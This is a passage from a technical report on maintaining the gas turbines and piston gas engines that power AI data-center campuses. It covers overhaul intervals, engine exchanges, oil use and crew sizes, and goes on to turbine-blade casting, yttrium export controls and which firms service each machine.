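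Most sites bring in a field team from the manufacturer or a repair firm for this specialist work, which requires a crane, lifting frames made for the engine, and precise measuring tools. The measurements must be precise because the gap between the blade tips and the casing is very small. If the gap is too wide, gas leaks past the blades and the turbine loses power, and if it is too narrow, the blades rub against the casing.

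Replacing the hot section takes the turbine out of service for about three days, according to the Idaho team. GE's figure agrees. In describing an upgrade for the basic LM2500, GE calculates that skipping two hot-section replacements saves 144 hours, or 72 hours each. GE's *Aeroderivative gas turbine repairs and maintenance* allows up to five days for exchanging parts of the engine on site.

Both figures apply only if a replacement hot section is ready when the turbine stops. The worn section then goes to a depot, a workshop that repairs and tests turbine engines, where technicians strip and recoat the blades that are still sound and scrap the rest. An owner without a replacement has to send the engine away and wait. GE's service centers can often exchange the worn sections in 60 days or less if the owner plans ahead and the parts are available.

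### The major overhaul at 50,000 hours

A major overhaul covers the compressor, bearings and power turbine as well as the hot section. A data center can't do this work in its own maintenance shop, so the crew lifts out the engine and sends it to a depot, where technicians take it apart into modules and then individual parts. They clean and measure each part, test it for cracks too small to see, and decide with the owner whether to reuse, repair or replace it. They then rebuild the engine, run it in a test cell and send it back.

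An engine has more than 3,000 blades, vanes and shrouds in the path of the air and gas, according to GE, and a full set costs several million dollars. Nobody knows how many can be reused until the engine is taken apart, so the price and completion date can change after work has begun.

VBR Turbine Partners' *Overview hot section & major overhaul process* gives these price ranges:

| Engine | Hot-section overhaul | Major overhaul |
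|---|---|---|
| LM2500 | €550,000–€1.2 million | €1.8 million–€2.5 million |
| LM6000 | €1.3 million–€2.2 million | €3.5 million–€4.5 million |

For an AI company, the lost time would cost far more than the work. If a gigawatt of computing earns $10 billion a year, as SemiAnalysis estimates, 30 MW earns about $820,000 a day. Losing that much capacity for four months would cost nearly $100 million.

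An overhaul realistically takes four months. PROENERGY guarantees to finish within 120 days of taking the engine into its workshop, not counting transport. GE Vernova advertises less than 50 days through its exchange program. GE's Houston workshop once returned a customer's LM2500 in 51 days, even though a hurricane closed the workshop for four of them. VBR's schedule is 255 days, but that includes planning beforehand and paperwork afterwards.

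Except for VBR's, these figures come from companies advertising their own workshops. LM2500 owners at the 2025 meeting complained that depots often took much longer than quoted, and some engines had been away for more than a year. One owner found that weekly calls to the depot sometimes helped.

### Engine exchange

Few owners leave a turbine idle while a depot works on its engine. Instead, a crew replaces the worn engine with another, in what is called an engine exchange. The crew disconnects the fuel, oil and air lines, the cables and the generator coupling, slides or lifts the engine out of its enclosure, and installs the replacement in reverse order. The generator, enclosure and most of the pipework stay in place. Manufacturers design turbine packages for these exchanges. Baker Hughes' *LM6000PF+ aeroderivative gas turbine* (2025) describes a package with a small frame on which the engine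 slides out.

GE says the swap takes two to three days. At a wood-panel factory in Spain, GE supplied a replacement LM2500 in four days, and the whole outage lasted a week instead of the two weeks expected for a standard overhaul.

The owner can keep the replacement for good and hand over the old engine, or lease one until its own comes back. Some owners insist on getting their own engine back because their permit lists its serial number. Others buy a spare and keep it on site. In its service brochure, PROENERGY promises to ship lease engines and hot sections within 24 hours from a stock worth $200 million.

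A spare engine also needs maintenance, because in a damp climate an idle engine can corrode badly enough for a depot to reject some of its parts. Robb reports in *Aeroderivative Gas Turbines* that a repair firm advises washing and drying the engine, protecting its fuel and oil systems against corrosion, and ideally storing it in a container filled with nitrogen.

An exchange shortens the outage but not the repair. At the plant described earlier, for example, seven of the nine aeroderivatives run at a time. If the operators share the running time equally, each turbine runs about 6,800 hours a year and reaches 50,000 hours after 7.3 years. If all nine started together, they would all be due for an overhaul at about the same time.

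If the plant had no spare engine and sent its nine engines away one at a time, for 120 days each, the last would come back almost three years after the first left. The plant would have no maintenance reserve during that time. One spare engine would restore the reserve, but the overhauls would take just as long. To finish in a month, the plant would need nine replacement engines from a supplier's pool. Operators can spread the overhauls over different years by running some turbines more than others from the start.

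*On-site power generation to leverage maximum uptime* (Diezinger and Krol, Siemens, 2019) recommends at least one extra turbine wherever the grid is unreliable. The extra turbine comfortably covers an engine swap of a few days but gives much less protection if a depot keeps the engine for a year.

### Why 25,000 hours is not a failure date

Owners use the interval to plan when to do the work. GE Vernova told the 2025 meeting that its standard intervals for the LM2500 were 25,000 hours for the hot section and 48,000 hours for the overhaul, or half of each on diesel. It described an inspection interval as the time a turbine that passes its borescope inspection should be able to run before the next one. How long the parts last depends on the turbine model and how the owner runs it.

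Hot-section parts lasted well under 25,000 hours at some owners' sites and nearly 50,000 at others. Several owners argued that the condition of the parts should determine when maintenance is done, and complained that budgets often treated 25,000 hours as guaranteed.

Combined Cycle Journal's *Aero perspectives* describes one reason for the early failures. First-stage turbine blades in the LM2500+G4, a more powerful version of the LM2500, had oxidized along their rear edges, particularly in turbines with water injection. Depots had to work on the blades early and scrapped more of them than usual. Some LM6000 owners reported early wear in the first turbine stage at low load, so running a turbine at low load may not always make it last longer.

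Most of this experience also comes from turbines that run differently from those at AI campuses. Of 310 LM6000s whose owners send data to a reliability database, only 30% run as a constant supply and more than half are peakers. Turbines at AI campuses start less often, so their hot sections could last longer than average, unless swings in computing load offset the benefit.

Even the 4,000-hour inspection can sometimes be delayed. Baker Hughes' *Extending inspection intervals for ExxonMobil’s critical gas turbines via digital condition-based maintenance* (2024) describes a natural gas liquefaction plant with 13 LM2500+G4 turbines. The company added sensors and software that estimate the remaining life of parts, automated some tests, and postponed work that the data showed to be unnecessary. This extended the interval from 4,000 hours to as much as 17,500 hours, or two years.

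Baker Hughes says the turbines have remained as reliable as before. It has an interest in saying so because it sells the monitoring service, but ExxonMobil was willing to try the service on some of its most important machines. Baker Hughes engineers watched the data throughout, and the crew still had to do whatever work the software identified as necessary, so the example doesn't show that a turbine can go two years without attention.

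Firms that sell parts and overhauls have less reason to lengthen the time between overhauls. VBR Turbine Partners' *Gas turbine overhaul* warns that owners who accept every recommended replacement pay more than they need to, though VBR earns money by advising owners which replacements to refuse.

A few parts do have firm limits. The disks that hold the blades spin so fast that a broken one can burst through the casing, and cracks in them grow with each start and stop. Manufacturers therefore limit the number of start-stop cycles for these parts, regardless of what a borescope inspection finds. A turbine at constant load uses up its cycles slowly. But if the owner has lost the records, a depot may have to assume a disk has reached its limit and scrap it, even if it has years of life left.

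### Industrial turbines and longer intervals

The industrial turbines at AI campuses follow a similar timetable. According to TWI, most makes typically need a combustor inspection at 8,000 hours, hot-section work at 24,000 and a major inspection at 48,000 to 50,000. These are equivalent hours, similar to GE's factored hours, and each manufacturer calculates them differently. These figures are only a rough guide for the Solar Titans and the Siemens SGT-400 and SGT-800, because the interval depends on the model, how it is run and the service contract.

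Solar Turbines' *Titan 130 Generator Set* offers a longer time between overhauls under suitable operating conditions. In *Gas Turbines of All Kinds Can Reduce Downtime with Upgrades*, Siemens's Gautam Chhibber says that owners of light industrial turbines can also get a longer interval by running them at lower load. GE's formula for its heavy-duty turbines does not extend the interval for running at lower load.

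Solar's turbines are industrial designs, but owners usually exchange their engines much as they would an aeroderivative's. *Turbomachinery Package Specification Titan 250 Generator Set* (Solar Turbines, 2008) includes an exchange program and lists engine-removal equipment among the accessories. Solar's *Gas Turbine Overhaul Solutions* lists overhauls and exchanges for the company's whole range, which now includes the Titan 350s at Abilene. A crew can also lift out the core of an SGT-400. The SGT-800 is much heavier, so it often makes more sense to open the casing and replace the hot parts in place. That avoids transporting the engine, but the turbine can't run until the crew has finished.

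Some newer designs need less frequent work. The LM9000, a GE aeroderivative of about 70 MW, can run for up to 36,000 hours between hot-section services and 72,000 between overhauls, according to Robb. Baker Hughes, which sells LM turbines to the oil and gas industry, offers an extended plan for the LM6000PF+ and requires a borescope inspection of that model only every 8,000 hours. GE's upgrade for the basic LM2500 doubles the expected life of the hot section to 50,000 hours, so it no longer has to be replaced halfway to the overhaul.

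| Turbine | Hot section | Major overhaul | Years to overhaul at constant running |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM2500 | 25,000 h | 48,000 h | 5.5 |
| LM6000PF+ | 25,000 h | 50,000 h | 5.7 |
| LM6000PF+, extended plan | 30,000 h | 60,000 h | 6.8 |
| LM9000 | up to 36,000 h | up to 72,000 h | 8.2 |
| Most industrial turbines | 24,000 h | 48,000–50,000 h | 5.5–5.7 |

Chhibber describes how Siemens doubled the maintenance interval for the power turbine of the SGT-A35, an aeroderivative that began as a Rolls-Royce jet engine. The power turbine runs cooler than the core. Engineers calculated its temperatures and stresses, then took apart a unit that had run for 50,000 hours. The blades were still strong enough, and the predicted creep was acceptable up to 100,000 hours. But the first row of vanes and the seals around the blade tips had oxidized, and the disks had worn slightly where they join. Siemens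 specified a protective coating and changed the tension of the bolts that hold the disks together.

With these changes, the power turbine needs an overhaul every 12 years instead of every six. Planned downtime over 25 years falls by only about 20%, presumably because the hotter core still has to be removed on its old schedule.

### Water, ammonia, sensors and batteries

Some LM turbines inject water into the combustor to cool the flame and reduce nitrogen oxides (NOx), a pollutant. The water must be almost free of minerals, because minerals leave deposits on the blades, so the site needs a treatment plant with pumps, filters and chemicals. The water lines can freeze in cold weather. One plant moved a water-injection pressure sensor into a heated space because freezing had tripped the turbine. LMS100 owners at the 2025 meeting said that replacement water pumps were hard to get. Turbines with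 a dry low-emission combustor avoid these problems, but the combustor needs careful tuning.

Many plants also remove NOx from the exhaust with a catalyst and a spray of ammonia. The crew has to keep the ammonia tank full, clean the spray nozzles and eventually replace the catalyst. If the ammonia runs out, the turbine can keep running, but it will probably exceed the limits in its emission permit. Salts from the ammonia are a more direct threat to operation at plants that use the exhaust heat to make steam. They can build up on the boiler tubes and restrict the exhaust flow, which reduces output and can trip the turbine.

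Fuel gas must enter the combustor at a higher pressure than the air inside. If the pipeline pressure is too low, the site needs gas compressors, and the turbines get no fuel if those compressors fail. Riverview overhauls its gas compressors every year, far more often than its turbines. Riverview's landfill gas arrives at low pressure and contains more contaminants than pipeline gas, so gas compressors at an AI campus should wear more slowly.

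The igniter lights the flame during a start and does nothing while the turbine runs, so a worn one may go unnoticed until the turbine trips and won't restart. The Riverview crew removes and inspects the igniters twice a year. It also calibrates the temperature sensors, because the control system can't always distinguish a false reading from a real one. The crew also tests the devices that shut the turbine down if it overheats or spins too fast.

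Batteries keep the controls working during a power failure and can run an emergency oil pump while the shaft slows down. If they are flat when the main pump loses power, the bearings may run without oil, so a minor electrical fault can lead to an engine exchange. The batteries that smooth swings in computing load are separate and much larger.

A technician can replace most of these parts in a few hours if there is a spare in the storeroom. Fuel nozzles are an exception because they need specialist repair. One repair firm told the 2025 meeting that this typically took three to four weeks and that spare nozzles to use in the meantime were scarce.

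Riverview's list of recommended spares for its two turbines has well over a hundred items. It includes 16 air-filter elements, 16 oil-filter elements, 20 fuel injectors, two igniter torches, a starter motor, and many fuses, valves, sensors and control modules. According to the plan, the manufacturer should ship most parts within 24 hours of an order. The list contains no turbine blades, vanes or main bearings.

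## What maintenance does a reciprocating gas engine need, and when?

A piston engine needs maintenance much more often than a turbine, although most of the jobs are small. Clarke Energy, which services Jenbacher engines, replaces their oil, filters and other consumables every 1,000 to 2,000 running hours, or every six to twelve weeks if the engine runs constantly. The complete overhaul comes later than a turbine's, at 60,000 to 80,000 hours.

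The frequent work follows from how the engine runs. A J624 has 24 cylinders and turns at 1,500 revolutions per minute, so each cylinder fires 12.5 times a second. Over 2,000 hours, each cylinder fires 90 million times, its valves slam shut just as often, and its piston slides about 79,000 km against the cylinder wall with only a film of oil between the metal surfaces. By contrast, a turbine has a steady flame, its blades spin without touching the casing, and its oil stays in the bearings, away from the combustion.

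### Oil

Some of the oil film burns along with the gas, so an engine uses up oil even if nothing leaks. Jenbacher's *Technische Beschreibung BHKW JMS 620 GS-N.LC* (2023), a German technical description that also covers the J624, puts oil consumption at 0.92 kg an hour at full load, or about 25 liters a day. The engine has a fixed refill pipe, so a storage tank can top it up.

The oil that stays in the engine gradually degrades. Heat oxidizes it, combustion makes it acidic, and the additives that neutralize the acid run out. The crew then has to stop the engine, drain the old oil and add about 1,000 liters of fresh oil. With a change every 2,000 hours, a J624 running constantly at full load uses about 9,200 liters of oil a year for topping up and 4,400 for oil changes.

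Laboratory tests of an engine's oil show when to change it and help detect wear and leaks. *Beyond the Owner's Manual* (Snyder and Devine, 2014), a Caterpillar guide to gas engines, recommends testing a sample every 250 hours until the first oil change, then less often once the trend is clear. Iron, chromium and copper in the oil come from engine parts as they wear. Silicon usually means dust is getting past the air filter, and glycol means coolant is leaking into the oil.

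Better oil can last much longer. In a two-year trial at a German university, an ExxonMobil oil raised the average time between oil changes from 1,900 to 4,300 hours on a J612, a 12-cylinder engine from the same family as the J624. ExxonMobil developed the oil with INNIO and sells it, so it had an incentive to publish a good result. Even if the J624 did as well, its total oil use would fall by only about a sixth, because it would still need 25 liters a day for topping up.

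Every 1,000 liters of stored oil would keep one running J624 topped up for about 40 days, or 27 days if the crew also keeps changing the oil every 2,000 hours. The 1,000 liters inside the engine add little to this reserve, because the oil pump needs most of it to keep the bearings supplied. Engines also burn more oil as they age. Snyder and Devine treat a 300% rise in oil consumption as a sign that an engine is due for a major overhaul. After such a rise, a J624 would burn 100 liters a day, and 1,000 liters of stored oil would last ten days.

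### Spark plugs, valves and load

Each spark wears away a little of the plug's electrodes. As the gap between them widens, the ignition system needs a higher voltage to produce a spark. Snyder and Devine put the life of ordinary plugs in high-compression engines at 2,000 to 4,000 hours. The J624's plugs fire inside a small separate chamber in each cylinder head and may wear differently, so this range is only a guide.

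Operators can monitor spark plug wear from the control room. On Caterpillar's scale, a new plug uses about 25% of the ignition system's output, and plugs start to fail above 90%. If one plug fails early, it makes sense to replace only that one, but if three or more fail within a short time, the rest are probably near the end of their lives too.

Valves wear into their seats, which closes the small gap needed between each valve and the mechanism above it. If the gap disappears, the valve can't shut completely, and hot gas leaks past and burns it. Technicians therefore reset the gap regularly. They also measure how far each valve stem sticks up, which shows how much the valve and seat have worn. Snyder and Devine suggest that the same person measure a given engine every time with the same tool, because small differences in technique can hide the trend.

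Pandey and colleagues say that running engines below full load reduces maintenance, and give an example with engines at about 80% output. But at low load, oil gets past the pistons and leaves deposits on the valves. Caterpillar's manuals generally require an engine that has spent a set time at or below 60% load to return to full load and burn the deposits off. If the computers' demand stays low, it is better for operators to stop some engines than to run all of them at half power.

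### Overhauls

The parts around the combustion chamber wear out first, so Caterpillar divides the heavy work into three kinds of overhaul. Snyder and Devine give these typical figures:

| Overhaul | Running hours | Main work | Service time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-end | 20,000 | New or rebuilt cylinder heads, with valves and seats | 24–36 hours |
| In-frame | 40,000 | Heads, pistons, cylinder liners, bearings and turbochargers | 36–60 hours |
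| Major | 80,000 | Complete rebuild, including gears and camshaft bearings | 200–250 hours |

A crew can do the first two without removing the engine block. For the major overhaul, the crew disconnects the engine from the generator and sends it to a workshop. The time in the table is for a 16-cylinder engine, so the 20-cylinder G3520 would probably take longer.

These intervals aren't fixed. Caterpillar's *Meet the Team Taking Down Your Costs* lists new heads at 25,000 hours and an in-frame overhaul at 50,000 for the related G3516, which drives gas compressors. The company was studying whether that engine could skip the in-frame overhaul and run until a major overhaul at 80,000 hours. Snyder and Devine say that owners who burn clean gas and track wear can safely exceed the intervals in the manual, which Caterpillar writes partly for remote engines that technicians seldom visit.

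A Jenbacher data sheet (2026) gives 60,000 hours before the first major overhaul for the J624 and its smaller relatives. Clarke Energy's *Upgrades, Repair & Overhaul* gives the same figure and also lists an intermediate service every 10,000 hours. The crankshaft should last until the major overhaul, although crankshafts have reportedly broken on some small engines at data centers. American sites must also maintain a gearbox, because without one a J624 running at 1,500 revolutions per minute would produce electricity at 50 Hz instead of the 60 Hz used in the United States.

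An owner can sometimes avoid waiting for a workshop overhaul by installing an exchange engine, which INNIO supplies as a short block, a more complete long block, or an entire generator set. A J624 engine weighs about 17 tonnes without its generator, so the crew needs a crane. Clarke Energy can also carry out some major overhauls at the customer's site, which isn't practical for an LM2500 gas turbine.

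### Medium-speed engines

Medium-speed engines turn more slowly, and Pandey and colleagues expect this to lower their maintenance costs, but the intervals aren't necessarily longer. Wärtsilä has published a schedule for the 50DF, an engine that can run on gas or liquid fuel. Every 2,000 hours, the crew stops the engine for about two days to check the valve clearances and safety devices, among other things. At 12,000 hours, the engine needs new turbocharger bearings and is out of service for four days.

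The overhaul at 18,000 hours covers the cylinder heads and pistons and typically takes 25 days. Wärtsilä also estimates ten days for a crew working around the clock in three shifts. The work goes faster if the owner has a "swing set" of reconditioned parts, since the crew can install these immediately and repair the worn ones later. Over the whole cycle, planned work stops the engine for 28 to 43 days, or about 4 to 5% of the time.

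The 34SG and 50SG, which Wärtsilä sells to data centers, burn only gas. They have spark plugs and don't need the 50DF's work on liquid-fuel injectors, so their schedule may be lighter. A 2.3 GW plant with 20 MW engines would have 115 of them and need about ten services a week at the 50DF's interval. But each service would take two days, so having fewer engines might not save much labor.

### The work at Shackelford County

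VoltaGrid's original plan for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County was for 2.3 GW. At the 4.25 MW that Holbrook and colleagues give for each J624, that is about 541 engines. If all of them ran constantly and needed a minor service every 2,000 hours, the number of services would be

541 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 = about 2,370 a year, or 46 a week

Some of the engines will be on standby. Pandey and colleagues estimate that redundancy makes the plant 10 to 17% larger. That leaves about 460 to 490 engines running on the hottest days, which would need 39 to 41 services a week. In mild weather the campus needs less cooling. If its load averaged 1.7 GW and the operators ran as few engines as possible, 400 would be enough, and they would need about 34 services a week. VoltaGrid now has a permit for 620 engines, which would need 52 services a week if they all ran.

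With 475 engines running on average, the crew would have roughly this much work once the engines were of mixed ages:

| Job | Running hours between jobs | Jobs per week |
|---|---|---|
| Minor service | 2,000 | 40 |
| Intermediate service | 10,000 | 8 |
| New cylinder heads, at Caterpillar's interval | 20,000 | 4 |
| Major overhaul | 60,000 | 1.3 |

If VoltaGrid starts all 541 engines within a year and shares the running time equally, their major overhauls will come due nearly eight years later, all within about a year of each other, at a rate of more than ten a week. The operators can spread the overhauls out by running some engines more than others from the beginning, as they can with turbines.

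At full load, 475 engines would burn about 12,000 liters of oil a day, and 40 oil changes a week would take another 40,000 liters. The plant would therefore need around 125,000 liters a week, or about five road tankers. A very large stock of a million liters would last eight weeks, or twelve if the crew only topped up the oil without changing it. The engines would also use 25,000 to 50,000 spark plugs a year if each plug lasted 2,000 to 4,000 hours.

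The size of the crew depends on how long a minor service takes. If it takes two technicians a ten-hour shift, forty services a week would take 800 hours, enough work for 20 people. Four sets of cylinder heads a week, each taking three people 36 hours, would occupy another 11. Looking at each engine for five minutes every day would take eight more. Staffing two control-room posts day and night takes about ten people.

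That makes 49, or nearly 60 with an allowance for vacations, illness and training. If a minor service took half as long, the total would be about 45, and if it took twice as long, about 80. These figures are rough and don't include major overhauls, unexpected repairs or storeroom staff, but a plant this size clearly can't rely on a few technicians who visit occasionally.

Maintenance costs little compared with what the campus would earn. Snyder and Devine's 2014 rule of thumb was 0.7 to 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for all maintenance, which comes to $104 million to $194 million a year at an average load of 1.7 GW, before inflation. At SemiAnalysis's figure of $10 billion a year per gigawatt for an AI cloud, the campus's 1.4 GW of computers would earn $14 billion a year.

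### How the work differs from a turbine's

A turbine plant of the same size would need many fewer maintenance visits. A 2.3 GW plant would have about 68 LM2500s, and a borescope inspection of each every 4,000 hours would mean three inspections a week. But heavy maintenance on a turbine depends on a specialist depot and a supply of nickel-alloy blades. An engine crew can replace cylinder heads, pistons and bearings on site, and many of the parts are ordinary steel or cast iron.

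The skills are also more common. Mechanics who have worked on ship engines, large trucks or oil-field compressors already know how to set valves, change bearings and replace pistons, although they would need some training on the specific engine. The skills are even more common for Enchanted Rock's 0.5 MW machines, which use truck-derived engines. Holbrook and colleagues say these are much simpler to install and maintain than a traditional turbine plant. A well-equipped machine shop could probably regrind a valve seat or make a simple shaft, but it would have more trouble making a turbocharger rotor, a spark plug or an ignition controller.

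An engine failure also takes less capacity offline. If a valve burns in one J624, the plant loses about 0.2% of its capacity until the crew changes the cylinder head. A broken blade in an LM2500 can shut down 34 MW and send the turbine to a depot for months.

Operators of a large fleet of identical engines can also take parts from some engines to repair others. The 541 engines have nearly 13,000 identical cylinders, so taking ten engines out of service would provide 240 cylinder heads and 240 pistons. The J612, J616 and J620 have the same bore and stroke as the J624, so some of their parts may also fit. Salvage works best for parts that fail at random, such as pumps and sensors. It is less useful for parts that wear steadily, because engines run for equal hours will all have worn heads at about the same time. Operators who wanted a useful reserve of such parts would have to keep some engines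 out of regular use from the start.

Taking oil and spark plugs from other engines doesn't help for long, either. A stopped J624 contains enough oil to top up another for at most 40 days, and that oil may already be due for replacement.

### Can an engine run for 11 years before major maintenance?

In February 2026, Latitude Media reported an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that a gas engine can run for 40,000 to 80,000 hours before its first major maintenance. According to the bank, an engine can therefore support a data center for more than 11 years at an 80% capacity factor (the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year).

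Only the top of Jefferies's range gives 11 years. The calculation also assumes that the engine runs at full power 80% of the time and sits idle the rest. An engine that runs all year at 80% power has the same capacity factor but accumulates more operating hours. Plants that spread their reserve over many engines tend to run them this way.

| Hours before major overhaul | Full power, 80% of the time | 80% power, all the time |
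|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 5.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 60,000 | 8.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 80,000 | 11.4 years | 9.1 years |

A J624 with the standard 60,000 hours therefore needs major work after about seven to eight and a half years. Holbrook and colleagues say that some Jenbacher packages can run for 80,000 hours first. Jenbacher's *Lifetime Extension Upgrade Type 6E/F/J-versions* also offers 80,000 hours for three versions of the engine family, but the upgrade includes a mandatory inspection and an overhaul of the engine's core, so the owner pays for some heavy maintenance before reaching that limit. The J624 in the German technical description appears to be a K version, which isn't on the upgrade's list.

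A Caterpillar engine reaches 80,000 hours on its normal schedule, but by then its cylinder heads have been replaced about three times and its pistons, liners, bearings and turbochargers once. So "major maintenance" in the Jefferies estimate must mean the complete rebuild in a workshop.

Over the 11 years a J624 would take to reach 80,000 hours, a crew following the 2,000-hour schedule would carry out 39 minor services, the first within four months. The crew would install about 450 to 950 spark plugs and use more than 120,000 liters of oil, over 100 times what the engine holds at one time.

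Manufacturers' intervals can also mean different things. Snyder and Devine explain that some are B10 figures, the age by which 10% of components will have needed repair or replacement, while others are B50 figures, the age by which half will have. An engine with a 30,000-hour interval may therefore be no more durable than a competitor's with a 20,000-hour interval. In a fleet of 541 engines, for a part with one per engine, about 54 would have needed work by the B10 age and about 270 by the B50 age.

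## Who can supply the parts and the overhauls?

Many companies sell oil and filters, and most countries have engine workshops that can recondition a cylinder head. First-stage turbine blades are much harder to get, because few foundries can cast them and airlines need blades from the same foundries. Several firms can overhaul a turbine, but most of them depend on these same few foundries for new blades.

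### How a foundry makes a turbine blade

A first-stage blade starts as a bar of nickel alloy. Aluminum in the alloy forms tiny hard particles that help the metal keep its shape, and heavy metals such as tungsten, tantalum and rhenium further slow its gradual deformation, called creep. Alloy makers melt the mixture in a vacuum because hot aluminum reacts with air. Of the five blade metals that Pandey and colleagues call rare earths (rhenium, cobalt, tantalum, tungsten and yttrium), only yttrium is one. Rhenium is a by-product of copper and molybdenum mining, so mines can't easily produce more when turbine makers want it.

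To form the blade's cooling passages, the foundry makes a ceramic core in their shape, then injects wax around it in the outer shape of the blade. Workers or robots repeatedly dip the wax in ceramic slurry to build a thick shell. Heat melts the wax out, leaving a blade-shaped gap between the shell and the core.

Furnace operators then pour in the molten alloy under vacuum and lower the mold out of the hot zone at a few millimeters a minute. The metal solidifies from the bottom up, starting at a water-cooled copper plate. Many crystals begin to grow there, but only one gets through the narrow spiral channel below the blade. That crystal grows until it fills the mold. If the mold moves too fast or cools unevenly, other crystals form and the foundry has to scrap the blade.

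After breaking off the shell, technicians dissolve the core with a hot caustic solution. They heat the blade almost to its melting point for several hours to spread the hard particles evenly through the metal. Inspectors etch the surface with acid to reveal stray crystals. They use X-rays to check the crystal's direction and look for pieces of core left inside. They also measure the walls, because a core that shifted during the pour leaves one wall too thin.

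The blade's root has to fit tightly into a slot in the turbine disk, so machinists grind it to its final shape. They then use lasers or electric sparks to make rows of cooling holes, many less than a millimeter wide. Drilling slightly too deep damages the opposite wall. Technicians blow air through the finished blade to confirm that enough comes out.

The coating goes on last. It has a metal layer rich in aluminum and, on many blades, a ceramic layer on top. The ceramic is mostly zirconium oxide. Pure zirconium oxide would crack and fall off because its crystal structure and volume change as it heats and cools, so coating makers add about 7% yttrium oxide to prevent the change.

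### Why so few companies can do it

A competitor can scan a blade and measure its shape to within a few hundredths of a millimeter, but the scan doesn't show how hot the mold was, how fast it moved or how much the metal shrank. The foundry has to work these out by trial and error for each blade design. According to BCG's *Fixing Aerospace’s Supply Chain for Casting and Forging*, cast parts can be accurate to a thousandth of an inch at best, and reaching that accuracy often takes extreme precision in temperature, pouring rate, molds and cores.

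A new supplier also has to show that its blades last. A blade can pass every inspection, then fail after 10,000 hours and wreck the engine. Testing takes time and engines, and few owners will lend a turbine worth tens of millions of dollars. Turbines that run cooler can use blades made of many crystals, which more foundries can cast. Such blades would be a more realistic product for a newcomer, although an LM6000 fitted with them would probably have to run well below its rating.

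Precision Castparts (owned by Berkshire Hathaway), Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters make most of the West's turbine blades and vanes. They supply makers of civilian and military jet engines as well as power plants. According to Pandey and colleagues, all but Consolidated Precision Products also produce their own alloys. Rolls-Royce also casts single-crystal blades in England for its own jet engines, and Russian and Chinese foundries supply engine makers in those countries. But a foundry that makes blades for another engine can't switch to an LM2500 blade without new tooling, trial castings and tests.

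The four casters have had reason to be careful about expanding. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, then orders collapsed. A second slump, from 2017 to 2022, overlapped with the fall in aircraft orders during the pandemic. The casters are much smaller than the companies they supply, so a third slump could hurt them more than it would hurt GE Vernova or Siemens Energy.

### Yttrium and China's export controls

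China supplies nearly all the world's yttrium. In April 2025 it introduced export controls on yttrium and several other rare earths, and in October it announced much wider ones. It suspended the October controls a month later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now lasts until January 10, 2027.

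China's April 2025 export controls on yttrium remain in place despite the suspension (Mining Weekly, *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension*, 2026). The Chinese government says it approves eligible export requests. A summit on November 19, 2026, produced no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

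At first the controls cut off almost all supply to the United States. China exported 17 tonnes of yttrium products there in the eight months after April 2025, down from 333 tonnes in the eight months before (Taipei Times, 2026). Lampert, Chen and colleagues of Reuters spoke to executives at two North American coating companies that had to pause production. One company was turning away smaller and foreign customers to save material for larger ones, including some engine makers. An independent depot with a small order could easily be turned away too.

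Supplies have since improved, but yttrium is still scarce outside China. *China's grip on rare earths remains tight amid Xi-Trump showdown*, published around the leaders' May 2026 meeting, reported that China's total yttrium exports were about half their level before the controls. Exports to the United States then rose in July (Smith, 2026, *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector*). On November 17, high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and about $9 in China, according to figures from the investment firm Sprott cited in *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026).

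Even at the North American price, yttrium oxide adds almost nothing to the cost of a blade. A ceramic coating 0.15 mm thick over 100 square centimeters weighs about 7.5 grams and contains about half a gram of yttrium oxide, worth less than a dollar. If nine-tenths of the material missed the blade during coating, the yttrium oxide would still cost less than $10. A plant's owner could store enough for decades in a cupboard, but would need a specialist coating shop to use it.

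Coating makers are also looking for substitutes for yttrium. Advance.hr's *Stari premazi kao zamjena za kineski itrij* (2026), a Croatian news report, describes Canada's National Research Council and industrial partners testing coatings from the 1970s and 1980s that contain no rare earths. Oerlikon Metco, a European coating company, already sells some such coatings. American suppliers have mostly tried the substitutes on less critical parts. The yttrium shortage had not reduced jet engine production by February 2026, so it is a smaller problem for turbine owners than the shortage of casting capacity.

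### Who services which machine

Work on the LM2500 and LM6000 is divided among three main companies because of how General Electric broke up. GE Aerospace makes the jet engines they are based on, GE Vernova sells and services the turbines for power plants, and Baker Hughes does the same mainly for the oil and gas industry. GE Vernova has service centers around the world, leases out engines and trains customers' crews. It also promotes smaller "Level 2" shops, which can exchange an engine's main sections locally so the owner doesn't have to ship the engine overseas. Only a Level 4 depot can take those sections apart and rebuild them from individual parts.

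GE has also licensed other companies to overhaul LM engines, including MTU in Germany, IHI in Japan and TransCanada Turbines in Canada. Licensed depots can use GE's repair instructions and buy GE's parts. This gives owners a choice of workshop, but a shortage of GE blades would probably affect the licensed depots as much as GE Vernova.

Owners of industrial turbines have fewer alternatives. Solar Turbines overhauls and exchanges its own Titans, and Siemens Energy services the SGT-400 and SGT-800. Independent firms can repair generators, casings and many worn parts, and some work on older Solar and Siemens models. The Titan 350 is so new that probably only Solar has much experience overhauling it. Airlines don't fly an engine related to the Titan, so there is no large stock of used parts for Titan owners to draw on.

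Parts and overhauls are easier to get for piston engines than for gas turbines. INNIO services Jenbachers directly and through distributors such as Clarke Energy, and Caterpillar relies on a large dealer network that also services trucks, mining equipment and ships. Wärtsilä has workshops in many ports because its engines are common on ships. Independent companies make pistons, liners, bearings and valves for many of these engines, and specialist firms such as Accelleron make many of the turbochargers. The electronic controls and the largest castings are harder to replace.

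| Machine | Manufacturer's service | Other firms that can do heavy work | Hardest parts to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM2500, LM6000 | GE Vernova, Baker Hughes | Licensed depots, PROENERGY | First-stage blades and vanes |
| Solar Titan | Solar Turbines | Some independents, mainly for older models | Hot-section parts, complete exchange engines |
| SGT-400, SGT-800 | Siemens Energy | Some independents, mainly for older models | Hot-section blades and vanes |
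| Jenbacher J624 | INNIO | Clarke Energy, independent engine workshops | Controls, ignition parts, turbochargers |
| Caterpillar G3520 | Caterpillar's dealers | Independent engine workshops | Controls, turbochargers |
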